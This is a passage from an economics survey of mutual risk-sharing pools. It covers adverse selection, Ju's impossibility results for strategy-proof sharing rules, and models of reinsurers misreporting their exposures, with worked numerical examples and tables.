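Low-risk members end up with an expected utility of 9, the same as if they had stayed alone. If types were public, they would average 9.06, because they would get 9 with a high-risk partner and 9.13 with a low-risk one. Measured in certain wealth, private information lowers the arrangement's value to low-risk members from 82.2 to 81.0 and raises its value to high-risk members slightly, from 60.6 to 60.9. Bourlès and Henriet conclude that low-risk members bear the whole loss from private information, as they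 do when they buy from insurers.

This conclusion depends on when members can refuse to take part. With public types, a low-risk member can refuse a partner known to be high-risk. If members instead had to join before meeting their partner, and the designer could then observe both types, the designer would still hold low-risk members down to 81.0 and give high-risk members 61.8. Compared with that arrangement, private information leaves low-risk members no worse off and high-risk members worse off by 0.9.

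How much low-risk members gain also depends on how the designer weights members' utility. With equal weights, the designer gives low-risk members only enough to make them join, because high-risk members are poorer on average and extra wealth is worth more to them. If the designer put more than about 1.7 times as much weight on low-risk members' utility as on high-risk members', low-risk members would be better off than if they stayed alone.

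### If members can go elsewhere

Bourlès and Henriet argue that mutual pools handle private information better than insurers do, because a pool that can keep an equal split loses no efficiency. But they measure this loss against what the same pool could achieve if risk types were public, so outside capital can still be worth more to members. When half of people are low-risk, the separate policies of competing insurers are worth 82.5 to low-risk customers and 62.5 to high-risk ones. If those policies were available at cost, both types would leave the two-member pool.

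Two low-risk people who could identify each other would do better sharing risk only with each other, since an equal split is worth 83.4 to each of them. *The Formation of Mutual Insurers in Markets with Adverse Selection* (Ligon and Thistle, 2005) uses private information to explain why so many small mutuals exist, even though they are unlikely to spread risk better than conventional insurers. In its model, low-risk people may strictly prefer a small mutual, but private information limits how large it can grow.

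People who can choose their partners may also sort themselves by risk. According to Jaramillo, Kempf and Moizeau in *Heterogeneity and the formation of risk-sharing coalitions*, when people differ only in risk, less risky people form groups with each other and reject riskier people. Greater differences in risk then lead to less sharing overall.

Low-risk people can also end up together if a pool offers less cover to the people most likely to need it. Xiang Hu Bao, run by Alibaba's financial affiliate in China, was the largest online platform on which members shared the costs of critical illness directly. It restricted cover for older people. Fang, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Risk Sharing and Fintech*, suggest that this could lead low-risk people to join the pool and high-risk people to buy ordinary insurance. In a discussion of that paper, Zhang (2024) reports that members fell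 ill at a seventh to a sixth of the rate among people with critical illness insurance. However, the pool especially attracted younger people, so some of the gap may reflect age, which isn't private information.

A pool can lose its safest members even when everyone's risk is public. Lukyanov (2025), in *Credit Access and Mutual Risk Sharing*, models a mutual that finances its members' projects and divides the returns equally. As the mutual grows, it takes on riskier projects, and each safe borrower gives up more to support the others. Past a certain size, all the safe borrowers leave for outside lenders. Below that size, they may all stay or all leave, because no safe borrower wants to be in a pool the others have left. Yet outside lenders also finance people the mutual turned away, so their arrival can benefit the membership as a whole even if the safe borrowers leave.

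### How people share risk in an experiment

Tausch, Potters and Riedl (2013), in *An Experimental Investigation of Risk Sharing and Adverse Selection*, tested whether people with good prospects put less into a shared pool. They put 120 students in groups of three. Each student would earn either 130 or 20 units of experimental money, and knew everyone's odds. Students chose in advance what percentage of their earnings to put into a common account, which paid out in proportion to those percentages.

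When all three students had even odds, they put in about 52% on average, although theory predicts that risk-averse people would share everything. In groups where the chances of earning 130 were 80%, 50% and 20%, the students with the best odds put in 17.9%, those with even odds 36.5%, and those with the worst odds 77.4%. Students with even odds faced the same gamble in both kinds of group, but they put in less when they expected the member with the best odds to hold back.

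The students responded to risk, but less than theory predicts. In equilibrium, those with the best odds would have put in nothing. Tausch and colleagues point out that some people may be willing to subsidize others. The students also had no chance to learn from earlier results. The experiment tests whether people join a fixed scheme when risks are public, so it doesn't show whether they would report their own risk honestly under a rule like Bourlès and Henriet's.

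### More members, linked losses and broken promises

Bourlès and Henriet expect their condition for equal sharing and the failure of the mutuality principle to carry over to larger groups and more than two levels of wealth, but they don't prove it. A full contract for a large group would be unwieldy. With ten members who may each have a loss, it would have to set each member's share of the total in 1,024 outcomes for every combination of reports.

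Equal sharing is harder to sustain when losses tend to happen together. Suppose the chance that a low-risk and a high-risk member both have a loss rises from 10% to 15%, while each member's own probability of loss stays the same. The low-risk member then has a loss alone 5% of the time, and the high-risk member 35% of the time. The threshold for an equal split rises from 4 to 7. Members' types can also be correlated, for example if high-risk people tend to meet each other. Bourlès and Henriet report that most of their results still hold in this case, but the reversed payment is less certain. They derive it for independent types in *Mutual Insurance with Asymmetric Information*, the 2008 working paper behind their article.

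The model also assumes that members keep their promises. When neither has a loss, each has 100, but the high-risk member still owes the other 18.1. Borch's result has the same limitation. *An ergodic theorem for multi-period mutual insurance* (2026) notes that a separate line of research examines whether members would honor an efficient arrangement if nobody could force them to.

This matters for interpreting evidence from villages in developing countries, where people share risk informally but their fortunes still depend partly on their own luck. Economists have mostly attributed this incomplete sharing to unenforceable promises. Bourlès and Henriet offer private information about risk as another explanation, and suggest looking at payments between people who have had the same outcome. Such payments would be a sign that people face different risks. If who paid whom depended on whether both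 had a good year or a bad one, that would point to private information.

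## Why no sharing rule is efficient, voluntary and proof against lying

The two-member rule in the previous section makes honesty the best choice only on average. In *Strategy-Proof Risk Sharing*, Ju (2003) asks whether an efficient and individually rational rule can make honesty the best choice whatever the others report. In Ju's model, everyone knows each member's pre-sharing wealth in each outcome and agrees on the odds, so nobody can lie about their exposure or probability of loss. A member's type is only how much they dislike risk.

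### When the total is certain

Suppose that exactly one of two members will lose 75, member 1 with probability 0.2 or member 2 with probability 0.8. Their total wealth is 125 either way. Consider a rule that leaves member 1 with 85 and member 2 with 40, whoever has the loss and whatever they report. These amounts are each member's expected wealth without sharing. If member 1 has the loss, member 2 pays 60 to member 1. If member 2 has the loss, member 1 pays 15 to member 2.

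This rule meets all three requirements. Both members are risk-averse, so they prefer these sure sums to staying alone. With square-root utility, member 1's expected utility rises from 9 to 9.22 and member 2's from 6 to 6.32. Neither bears any risk, so no further trade could benefit both. Reports have no effect, so nobody can gain by lying.

Other ways of dividing the 125 fail at least one requirement. Ju (2001), in *Strategy-Proofness versus Efficiency in Exchange Economies*, points out that equal division is efficient and strategy-proof when the total is certain. But member 1 would refuse 62.5, because staying alone is worth 81 to them. A rule could instead give member 2 the least they would accept, which is the 36 that staying alone is worth to them, and give member 1 the other 89. Member 2 would then claim to be almost indifferent to risk, because the rule would have to offer such a person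 nearly 40 to join.

The same lie defeats any rule that gives a member less than the average of their own wealth. Everyone must therefore get at least that average, and since the averages add up to the total, nobody can get more. Ju proves this for any number of members and outcomes. Without aggregate risk, a rule is efficient, individually rational and strategy-proof if and only if it gives each member something they value exactly as much as receiving the average of their own wealth for certain. Ju describes these rules as trade at fixed prices, where the price of a unit of wealth in any outcome is the probability of that outcome.

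### When the total is uncertain

If the total varies, someone has to bear the aggregate risk. Who should bear it depends on how much each member minds risk, and the rule's only information about that is the members' reports. Ju's second theorem states that with aggregate risk, no rule is efficient, individually rational and strategy-proof.

An example with two members shows why. Member 1 has 100 for certain. Member 2 has 100 but loses 75 with probability 0.2, so their total is 200 or 125. Suppose member 1 is risk-neutral and member 2 has square-root utility. Efficiency then requires member 1 to bear all the risk, which leaves member 2 with a fixed amount.

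That sum must be exactly 85. If it were higher, member 1 would average less than 100 and refuse to join. If it were lower, member 2 could get more by claiming to be almost risk-neutral, because an efficient rule would still give them a sure sum, but it would have to be close to 85 to make them join. So member 2 gets 85, and member 1 takes on all the risk and earns nothing for it, ending up with either 115 or 40, which averages 100.

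If member 1 also claims to have square-root utility, efficiency requires each member to receive a fixed fraction of the total. A person with square-root utility and a sure 100 would join only if given at least 54.5% of the total. That share averages 100.8, and member 1, being risk-neutral, cares only about the average and so gains by lying. This argument uses only the three requirements, so no rule can meet all of them here.

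Ju's general proof also relies on a risk-neutral member who pretends to be cautious. It requires the rule to work for many patterns of initial wealth, including some in which one member owns most of the total. Ju left open whether the impossibility holds for every fixed pattern.

With two members, giving up voluntary participation hardly helps. By Ju's third theorem, when there is aggregate risk, a rule for two members is efficient and strategy-proof if and only if it is dictatorial, meaning that one member gets all the wealth in every outcome, whatever anyone reports. This holds even if initial wealth is fixed.

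To prove it, Ju considers members whose risk aversion doesn't change with their wealth. An efficient and strategy-proof rule would have to give a risk-averse member the same average wealth whatever level of risk aversion they reported. But efficiency also requires members who report more risk aversion to bear less of the risk. A member could therefore exaggerate their risk aversion to get a safer position with the same average wealth, unless the rule gave them everything or nothing.

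With three members, a rule can be efficient and strategy-proof without a single dictator, but it isn't much fairer. For example, member 3's reported attitude to risk could decide whether member 1 or member 2 takes everything. Member 3 gets nothing in either case, so has no reason to lie.

Waiting until after the losses to ask members what they should get doesn't help, because by then there is only a sum of money to divide and everyone wants more of it. *Strategy-proof Sharing* (2003) proves that a rule for dividing such a good is strategy-proof if and only if nobody can change their own share by changing their report. Equal division is the only such rule that treats members symmetrically.

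### How a lie about risk aversion pays

Markets share risk efficiently if everyone takes the price as given, but a member of a small pool can influence the price. Suppose member 1 holds a risk with an average of zero and a variance of 1, and member 2 holds none. Each values a position at its average minus *a* times its variance, where *a* is their risk aversion, and the true *a* is 1 for both. An organizer asks each member for their *a* and, based on their answers, sets the price at which member 1 would hand over exactly as much of the risk as member 2 would take.

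At a price of *p* for the whole risk, a member with risk aversion *a* wants to bear a fraction *p*/(2*a*) of it. If both members are honest, the price is 1 and each bears half. Member 1 pays 0.5 and bears a variance of 0.25, for a total payoff of −0.75, compared with −1 from keeping the whole risk. Member 2 receives 0.5 and also bears a variance of 0.25, for a gain of 0.25, so their combined payoff is −0.5.

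If member 1 reports a risk aversion of 0.5, they seem less eager to shed the risk, and the price drops to 0.667. Member 1 hands over only a third of the risk and pays 0.222 for it. They bear a variance of 0.444, so after the payment their position is worth −0.667, which is better than −0.75. The joint result falls to −0.556.

Member 1 does best by reporting half their true risk aversion, whatever member 2 reports. Member 2's best reply is to exaggerate their own risk aversion, because a seller of cover who seems reluctant gets a higher price.

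| Reported risk aversion (member 1, member 2) | Share of the risk that moves | Member 1 | Member 2 | Joint result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 (both honest) | 1/2 | −0.75 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| 0.5, 1 | 1/3 | −0.667 | 0.111 | −0.556 |
| 0.5, 1.5 | 1/4 | −0.75 | 0.125 | −0.625 |

When both members lie as well as they can, member 1 does exactly as well as under honest reporting and member 2 does worse.

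### When members disagree about the odds

The favorable case requires the members to agree about the odds. Suppose again that exactly one member will lose 75, but member 1 thinks the chance of being the one who loses is 0.2, while member 2 thinks member 1's chance is 0.3. Giving them 85 and 40 for certain is no longer efficient. Member 1 could agree to pay member 2 an extra 3 if member 1 has the loss, and to receive an extra 1 if member 2 has it. Each expects to gain 0.2 from this bet, and with square-root utility both would accept it.

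How much the two members should bet depends on how much they dislike risk, so the rule again has to rely on their reports. Ju's fourth theorem states that for two members without aggregate risk, an efficient, individually rational and strategy-proof rule exists if and only if they agree on the odds. This holds even when everyone knows each member's beliefs. The proof uses members who dislike risk so little that only the largest possible bets are efficient. A strategy-proof rule would have to assign the same bet to all such pairs, but no single bet is acceptable to both members of every pair. If beliefs are also private, the only efficient and strategy-proof rules for two members are dictatorial.

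Doubt about the odds has a different effect from disagreement about them. Ju reports that when the total is certain, more rules meet all three requirements if members consider several sets of odds possible and judge each position by its worst average across those sets.

### Earlier results about trade

Economists often treat wealth in each outcome as a separate good. Someone who buys fire insurance gives up some wealth if there is no fire to have more if there is one. Risk sharing is then a form of exchange. Ju's theorems extend a series of impossibility results about exchange, which began with Leonid Hurwicz.

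Hurwicz showed in 1972 that with two people and two goods, no rule for exchange is efficient, individually rational and strategy-proof. In 1979, Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin replaced individual rationality with the much weaker requirement that nobody be a dictator, but their proof relied on allowing discontinuous preferences. Zhou removed that assumption in 1991. Serizawa and Weymark later showed that in larger groups, no efficient and strategy-proof rule can guarantee everyone even a minimum level of consumption.

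These proofs don't settle the case of risk sharing, because they allow a wide range of preferences. Ju notes, for example, that Zhou's argument relies on preferences with kinks. Members who maximize expected utility and agree on the odds have far fewer possible preferences, so a rule has fewer lies to deter. That is why a rule can be efficient, voluntary and strategy-proof when the total is certain, and why Ju needed new proofs for when it isn't. The existence of such a rule also depends on members sharing only money. With two members and two or more goods in each outcome, only dictatorial rules are efficient and strategy-proof, whether or not there is aggregate risk.

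### Settling for honesty on average

A weaker requirement is that honesty be best only on average. To see what this achieves, suppose one of the two members has to bear all of the risk. Whoever bears it suffers a loss equal to their own risk aversion, *a*, which is now private and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Member 1 starts with the risk, which should move to member 2 whenever member 2's *a* is lower.

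If everyone knew both numbers, the two members would only have to agree on a price. With *a* at 0.8 for member 1 and 0.3 for member 2, any payment between 0.3 and 0.8 would leave both better off. More generally, *Designing entry-monotone risk-sharing pools* shows that side payments can make everyone willing to accept an efficient division of the risk if members value an extra guaranteed sum at its face value.

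For private types, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet devised what economists call the expected-externality mechanism. Each member pays the other the average cost that their report imposes on the other. In the example, a member who reports r passes the risk to the other whenever the other's *a* is below r. This happens with probability r and then costs the other r/2 on average, so the member pays r²/2. A member whose true risk aversion is *a* therefore expects a total cost, before counting what the other pays them, of

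*a*(1 − r) + r²/2,

which is lowest when r = *a*. Honesty is best on average, the risk always goes to the right member, and whatever one member pays the other receives.

The mechanism isn't strategy-proof. A member with an *a* of 0.6 who found out that the other member's was 0.9 would have to bear the risk anyway, and would report 0 to avoid paying 0.18. The mechanism also works only if members agree on how likely each type is and value an extra dollar equally at every level of wealth. With square-root utility, the payments would change how much risk members were willing to bear.

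Participation is a more serious problem. Each member receives an average of 1/6 from the other. If member 2's *a* is 1, they never take the risk but still pay 1/2, so joining leaves them with a net loss of 1/3. If member 1's *a* is 0, they always keep the risk, which doesn't bother them, and gain 1/6. Member 1 would have to pay member 2 a fixed amount of at least 1/3 for every type of member 2 to join, but some types of member 1 would pay no more than 1/6.

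Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no other payments can solve this problem. Their theorem concerns a buyer and a seller who each privately know what an object is worth to them, where either might value it more. No mechanism is then efficient, individually rational and Bayesian incentive compatible without outside money. This is because any two efficient mechanisms under which honesty is best on average give each type of member the same expected result, apart from a fixed sum. So every such mechanism in the example falls short by the same 1/6, which is also the entire average gain from moving the risk to the right member.

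An outsider willing to pay the 1/6 could even make honesty each member's best choice whatever the other reported, using a method due to Clarke and Groves. If *a* were 0.8 for member 1 and 0.3 for member 2, member 1 would pay 0.3, member 2 would receive 0.8, and the outsider would supply the difference. Each member's report affects only whether the risk moves, not the price that member pays or receives.

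Without outside money, voluntary members do best on average by moving the risk only when member 1's *a* is at least 1/4 higher than member 2's. They then get 84% of the possible gain, because the moves they forgo would have helped only a little.

The members could avoid this loss by committing to the mechanism before they learn their own types. Member 1 would then gain 1/3 on average and member 2 would lose 1/6, so a fixed payment between those amounts from member 1 to member 2 would make both willing to sign. The loss also depends on the members' unequal starting position. If a coin toss would otherwise decide who bore the risk, every type of either member would gain at least 0.04 from the expected-externality mechanism, and no fixed payment would be needed. Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987) found a similar result for business partners who want to separate, as long as their shares are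 not too unequal.

### Fixing the terms in advance

If members want a rule that is strategy-proof and lets them refuse to take part, they have to give up some efficiency. Barberà and Jackson showed in 1995 that when exchange rules don't have to be efficient, the strategy-proof ones are roughly those where people trade in proportions that nobody's report can alter. Ju observes that these rules remain strategy-proof for risk sharing, although other rules might be too.

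In the earlier example, where the members can split the risk, the pool could fix the price at 1. Each member says how much they want to trade, and they trade the smaller of the two amounts. No report affects the price, and a lie can only move the amount further from what the member wants. If both have a risk aversion of 1, they trade half the risk, which is efficient. But if member 1's risk aversion is 0.5, member 1 prefers to keep all the risk at that price. The joint result is then −0.5, although −0.333 was possible.

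The table compares the rules for the risk that the members can't split. The fixed payment is 0.5, so the risk moves only if member 1's *a* is above 0.5 and member 2's is below.

| Rule | Honesty is best | Average joint gain | Outside money | Can members refuse once they know their type? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke–Groves payments | Whatever the other reports | 0.167 | 0.167 on average | Yes |
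| Expected externality | On average | 0.167 | None | No |
| Best voluntary rule | On average | 0.141 | None | Yes |
| Fixed payment | Whatever the other reports | 0.125 | None | Yes |

### Letting members set prices for each other

Members of a small pool may know far more about each other than an organizer does. *Price & Choose* (Echenique and Núñez, 2022) describes a procedure that uses this knowledge. In its example, a divorcing couple know each other's preferences, but the arbitrator doesn't. One spouse sets a price for every possible settlement, and the prices must add up to zero. The other chooses a settlement and pays its price, or receives money if the price is negative.

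The procedure always leads to an efficient choice in equilibrium, where each person acts in their own interest at every step and expects the other to do the same. The first person's best strategy is to set prices that make the second indifferent between all the options. If the second person strictly preferred some options, the first could adjust the prices slightly and collect more without changing the choice. In equilibrium, the second person then chooses the option that is best for the first, because otherwise the first would have made that option slightly cheaper. Since the second person is equally well off with every option, this choice is also the best for the two together.

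*Full Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Optimal Risk Sharing on an Infinite Menu* (Ogaku, 2025) applies this to insurance syndicates whose members have to share large losses that they can't pass on to outside markets. Such a loss can be divided in infinitely many ways, so members post price schedules that cover every possible division. Each member in turn posts a schedule for the next, and the last member chooses the division. The result is efficient even if members disagree about the odds. By Ju's fourth theorem, no rule that is both strategy-proof and voluntary can achieve this.

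Ogaku assumes that an extra guaranteed sum raises a member's valuation by exactly that amount, so the proof doesn't cover square-root utility. Members must also commit to the procedure in advance and know one another's attitudes to risk and beliefs about the odds.

The commitment matters because members can lose by taking part. Suppose the two members who can't split a risk have *a* = 0.8 and *a* = 0.3, and both know this. Member 1, who has the risk, goes first and has member 2 choose whether to take the risk and receive 0.15 or leave it and pay 0.15. Member 2 loses 0.15 either way and would have been better off staying out.

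Echenique and Núñez suggest auctioning the right to go first, and Ogaku shows that this auction divides the gain equally in a syndicate. But both measure the gain relative to each member's average payoff across all the options, which in the example include member 2 taking the risk without payment. The auction leaves member 1 with −0.275 and member 2 with −0.025, so member 2 still loses slightly by taking part.

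*Sequential Pricing Mechanisms for Surplus Division* (Funaki, Koriyama and colleagues, 2026) lets the second person reject the prices and choose any option without a payment. Member 2 can then leave the risk where it is without paying, so member 1 has to offer 0.3 to get rid of it. This protects member 2, but only because member 1 sets the prices. If member 2 sets them, member 1 can reject them and hand over the risk for free. Whether the right to reject makes a pool voluntary therefore depends on which options are available and who chooses last.

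Funaki and colleagues report that both procedures usually led to an efficient choice in a laboratory experiment with two people and two options. They also cite work by Aghion and co-authors showing that many sequential procedures of this kind no longer guarantee the desired outcome if people's knowledge of each other is even slightly incomplete.

In the example, the original procedure can lead to an inefficient choice if member 1 is slightly wrong about member 2's *a*. If member 1 believes it is 0.3 but it is really 0.4, member 2 loses 0.25 by taking the risk at member 1's prices and 0.15 by leaving it, so the risk stays with member 1, at a cost of 0.8 instead of 0.4. Member 1 could offer more to be safe, but how much more depends on what they think member 2's *a* might be. Once types are private, the revelation principle applies to this procedure like any other, so if members are also free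 to refuse, Myerson and Satterthwaite's result applies too.

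## How large members distort a small pool

Members can misstate the risks they bring to a pool even if everyone knows how much each member dislikes risk. Anthropelos models institutions that submit their exposures to an efficient sharing rule, and shows how large these misstatements are and what they cost. The members, such as reinsurers, are few enough for each one's report to affect the price. The model assumes that they agree on the odds and that the rule uses the exposures they submit, even if they know one another's true exposures.

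### The rule and the best report

As before, a member with risk aversion *a* values a position at its average minus *a* times its variance. A member's risk tolerance is 1/*a*, and s is its share of the group's total risk tolerance. Suppose the members submit exposures that add up to B. Member i hands over its submitted exposure Bᵢ and takes back a share sᵢ of the total, so its contract pays

Cᵢ = sᵢB − Bᵢ.

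The price of this contract is

average of Cᵢ − 2A × Cov(Cᵢ, B),

where A is 1 divided by the group's total risk tolerance, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities move together. A contract that pays out when the group as a whole does badly has a negative covariance with B, so it costs more than its average payout. A member who takes on a risk that the pool has a lot of pays less than the average, or receives money. The contracts add up to zero and so do the prices, so the pool needs no outside capital.

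If every report is true, the result is efficient. But Anthropelos shows that a member with a true exposure of Xᵢ does best by submitting

Bᵢ = Xᵢ/(1 + sᵢ) + [sᵢ²/(1 − sᵢ²)] × (the sum of the others' reports).

In the first term, the member understates its own exposure, and in the second, it claims some exposure to the others' risks. Both distortions increase with s. A member with a tenth of the group's risk tolerance submits 91% of its own exposure and claims 1% of everyone else's, while a member with half the group's risk tolerance submits 67% and claims 33%.

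### Two identical reinsurers

Suppose reinsurer 1 covers hurricanes and reinsurer 2 covers earthquakes. The two risks are independent, each with mean zero and variance 1, and both reinsurers have a risk aversion of 1. If both are honest, each takes half of each risk. This halves the variance each bears, from 1 to 0.5, and no money changes hands.

Now suppose reinsurer 2 is honest, while reinsurer 1 submits a fraction x of its hurricane risk and claims that an earthquake would also cost it a fraction y of what it would cost reinsurer 2. Reinsurer 1 then passes on x/2 of the hurricane risk and takes on (1 − y)/2 of the earthquake risk. Its payoff is

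−(1 − x/2)² − [(1 − y)/2]² + (1 − y²)/2 − x²/2.

The first two terms are the variance reinsurer 1 bears, and the last two are the money it receives for taking on earthquake risk minus the money it pays to shed hurricane risk. Starting from the truthful report (x = 1, y = 0), submitting slightly less hurricane risk reduces what it pays by twice as much as it increases the variance. Claiming a little earthquake risk reduces how much of that risk it takes on but hardly changes the payment it receives, because the pool now seems to have more earthquake risk and pays more per unit for bearing it. The payoff is highest when x is 2/3 and y is 1/3.

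Reinsurer 1 then sheds a third of its hurricane risk, takes on a third of the earthquake risk, and receives 0.222, even though the two risks are equally large.

| | Reinsurer 1 | Reinsurer 2 | Joint result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Both honest | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Only reinsurer 1 misreports | −0.333 | −0.778 | −1.111 |
| Both misreport (equilibrium) | −0.625 | −0.625 | −1.25 |

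Reinsurer 2 has the same incentive. Each one's best reply is two-thirds of its own exposure plus one-third of the other's report:

B₁ = ⅔X₁ + ⅓B₂ and B₂ = ⅔X₂ + ⅓B₁.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives B₁ = ¾X₁ + ¼X₂, and the same calculation gives B₂ = ¼X₁ + ¾X₂. Each reinsurer takes back half of the total, so it passes on only a quarter of its own risk instead of the efficient half. It keeps three-quarters of its own risk and takes on a quarter of the other's, so its variance is (3/4)² + (1/4)² = 0.625. Pooling therefore reduces each reinsurer's variance by 0.375 instead of 0.5, and a quarter of the gain is lost.

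Both reinsurers would be better off if they traded more. But if they agreed to submit their true exposures, each would do better by breaking the agreement.

### How a less risk-averse member can gain

If reinsurer 1's risk aversion is only 0.5, it has two-thirds of the group's risk tolerance. In equilibrium, it reports two-thirds of its hurricane risk and also claims to hold two-thirds of the other's earthquake risk. Reinsurer 2 reports five-sixths of its earthquake risk and claims to hold a twelfth of the other's hurricane risk. Their reports add up to one and a half times the actual earthquake risk, but only three-quarters of the actual hurricane risk. Reinsurer 2 therefore pays more per unit to shed its risk than it would if both reported truthfully, while reinsurer 1 pays less.

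Each reinsurer again passes on half the efficient amount of risk. But reinsurer 1 now receives 0.25, more than the 0.222 it would have received for the full trade if both had been honest. Its gain from joining the pool rises from 0.278 to 0.347, while reinsurer 2's falls from 0.556 to 0.278.

With two members, trade is half the efficient amount and the group loses a quarter of the possible gain, whatever their attitudes to risk, but how they divide the loss depends on those attitudes. Anthropelos shows that a member gains from the game if its risk aversion is less than two-thirds of the other's. The less risk-averse member cares more about the price and less about getting rid of its risk, so it is willing to trade less in return for better terms. This is true even of a member with no risk of its own that joins only to earn money by bearing other people's.

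### More members

In a pool of n members with equal risk aversion, each has 1/n of the group's risk tolerance. They trade (n − 1)/n of the efficient amount, so the shortfall is 1/n. They lose only 1/n² of the gain from trade, because the last units of trade, made when members are already close to the efficient position, reduce the total cost of risk the least.

| Members | Trade, as a share of the efficient amount | Share of the gain lost |
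|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 67% | 11% |
| 5 | 80% | 4% |
| 10 | 90% | 1% |

The loss also disappears in large pools whose members differ, provided that no member's exposure grows without limit and that everyone's risk aversion stays between two fixed positive numbers. The second condition means that each member's share of the group's risk tolerance becomes negligible as the pool grows. Adding speculators, who have no risk of their own to share, also makes the pool more efficient because it reduces existing members' influence over the price.

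Adding members doesn't solve the problem if one of them stays large. Suppose one reinsurer always has half of the group's risk tolerance, however many small ones share the other half. As the number of small reinsurers grows, their reports become almost honest, but the large one still trades only two-thirds of the efficient amount with them. The group therefore loses a ninth of the gain from sharing risk between the large reinsurer and the rest.

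The pool's customers can lose as well. In an extension of the model, clients want to insure a risk at any price, and the members share it along with their own risks. Each member claims to hold some of the clients' risk already, which makes that risk look more abundant and raises the price of covering it. If the members are equally risk-averse and the clients' risk is independent of theirs, the part of the premium above expected claims is n/(n − 1) times what it would be if all n members were honest. Misreporting therefore doubles this part when there are two members and raises it by 11% when there are ten.

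### When members can misstate only the size of their own risk

An insurer might hesitate to report risks it obviously doesn't have, since this could damage its relations with the other members. In a variation of the model, Anthropelos lets members choose only what fraction of their own exposure to submit. This could fit reinsurance, where companies may know what kinds of risk their competitors cover but not exactly how much.

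If two identical reinsurers with independent risks cannot claim each other's risks, each submits two-thirds of its exposure. They exchange a third of their risks, which leaves each with a variance of 0.556, and they lose a ninth of the gain from sharing. If they could claim each other's risks, they would exchange only a quarter of their risks and lose a quarter of the gain.

The restriction can also stop the less risk-averse member from profiting. The table shows each reinsurer's gain from joining the pool when their risk aversions are 0.5 and 1.

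| What they can report | Reinsurer 1 (*a* = 0.5) | Reinsurer 2 (*a* = 1) | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the truth | 0.278 | 0.556 | 0.833 |
| Any exposure | 0.347 | 0.278 | 0.625 |
| Any fraction of their own exposure | 0.225 | 0.540 | 0.765 |

When reinsurer 1 can't claim any earthquake risk, it can't make that risk look more abundant. Reinsurer 2 understates its earthquake exposure, so reinsurer 1 earns less for bearing earthquake risk and ends up worse off than if both had reported honestly.

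Members may even overstate their exposure if their risks are correlated. For example, a small reinsurer might have the same risk aversion as its larger partner, whose losses vary three times as much and who reports honestly. If the correlation between their losses is 0.8, the small reinsurer does best by submitting 147% of its exposure. The pool will give it half of the partner's risk, which tends to cause losses at the same time as its own, so it wants to shed more of its own risk. If the correlation is −0.8, it does best by submitting nothing, because the partner's risk already offsets its own.

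Institutions can also share risk by trading standard contracts. Each institution states how much it wants to buy or sell at every price. In the model of *Effective risk aversion in thin risk-sharing markets* (2017), a trader's risk tolerance determines how strongly this demand responds to the price, and its exposure determines the overall level. Anthropelos lets traders misstate only the level and finds the same distortions as in the pool. Earlier models, in which traders choose how strongly their demand responds to the price, have no equilibrium with only two traders.

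### Misreporting beliefs about the odds

Members who know each other's exposures may still disagree about how likely losses are. In *Equilibrium in Risk-Sharing Games*, Anthropelos and Kardaras (2014) study a pool that applies an efficient sharing rule to the beliefs its members report. Each member's risk tolerance is public and doesn't change with wealth. The model treats exposure as part of a member's beliefs. Someone who would lose money in an earthquake wants an earthquake payout as much as someone with no exposure who thinks earthquakes are more likely, so the rule can treat the two alike.

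Under this rule, members receive money in outcomes that they report as relatively likely, and pay money in outcomes that they report as relatively unlikely. The price of a payout in any outcome depends on a weighted average of the reported probabilities. A member's best report divides the true probability of each outcome by

1 + C/D,

where C is what the member's contract pays in that outcome and D is the others' total risk tolerance, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. The member therefore understates the probability of outcomes in which it will receive money, which makes those payouts cheaper. It overstates the probability of outcomes in which it will have to pay, and so earns more for covering them. Members report their true beliefs only if they don't trade.

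This changes the kind of contract they sign as well as its size. In the first model, two members sign the efficient contract at half size, but here no member ever agrees to pay more than D. Anthropelos and Kardaras point out that real contracts often limit what each side can owe, whereas the efficient contracts in this model may set no limit.

The cap can greatly reduce the value of a contract to its members. Suppose two members each have a risk tolerance of 1 and disagree about the average of a normally distributed quantity with a standard deviation of 1. One thinks the average is 3 and the other thinks it is −3. If both reported honestly, each would value the resulting contract at 4.5. In equilibrium, neither will pay the other more than 1, so each values the contract at less than 1.

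In equilibrium, members can understate a probability only up to a limit. A member's true probability for an event, meaning their own belief adjusted for exposure, is at most (N − 1)/(1 − s) times the probability they report, where N is the number of members and s is again the member's share of the group's risk tolerance. With two equal members, this ratio is 2, so a member whose true probability is 0.2 won't report less than 0.1. If one of the two members has 90% of the risk tolerance, the ratio is 10 for that member and only 1.11 for the other.

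This bound is a weak guarantee of honesty. It limits how much members can understate a probability, but not directly how much they can overstate one. With N equal members the ratio is N, so the bound becomes looser as the pool grows, even though each member then has less influence. Anthropelos and Kardaras also show that members cannot all understate the probability of the same event.

As in the first model, a member with a high enough risk tolerance prefers the game to honest sharing. When one of two members is almost risk-neutral, it gains almost nothing from honest sharing, because the prices nearly match its own beliefs. In the game, it profits at the expense of the other member, who loses more than the first one gains. The other member still reports almost honestly, because it cares more about getting cover than about getting a good price. An equilibrium exists for any number of members.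 It is unique for two members, but it is not known whether it is always unique for three or more.

### Evidence from small markets

Anthropelos cites only indirect evidence for these models, and it comes from securities markets. Several studies found that large institutions had some influence over the prices they traded at, and others found that dealers on the NASDAQ stock market sometimes placed their orders strategically. These studies suggest that large traders use their influence over prices when they have it, but they didn't compare the exposures that members of a pool declared with their real ones. Anthropelos gives reinsurance as an example of a market with too few companies to be competitive, but doesn't measure how much reinsurers misreport.

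Prices alone might not reveal the problem. When members are equally risk-averse and have no outside clients, their understated and invented exposures cancel out in the total, so prices are the same as if everyone were honest. The only change is that members trade less. An investigator would have to show that members were keeping more of their own risk than efficient sharing requires, and rule out other reasons for this, such as a partner requiring them to keep some as proof of good faith.

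High prices wouldn't prove that members were misstating their exposures either. *Subgame Perfect Nash Equilibria in Large Reinsurance Markets* (2025) models reinsurers that compete by quoting prices for insurers' risks. Under certain assumptions, the second-lowest true valuation of a risk determines the lowest price quoted for it. The reinsurer with the lowest valuation can therefore charge more than that valuation without misreporting anything.

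## False and inflated claims, and how insurers audit them

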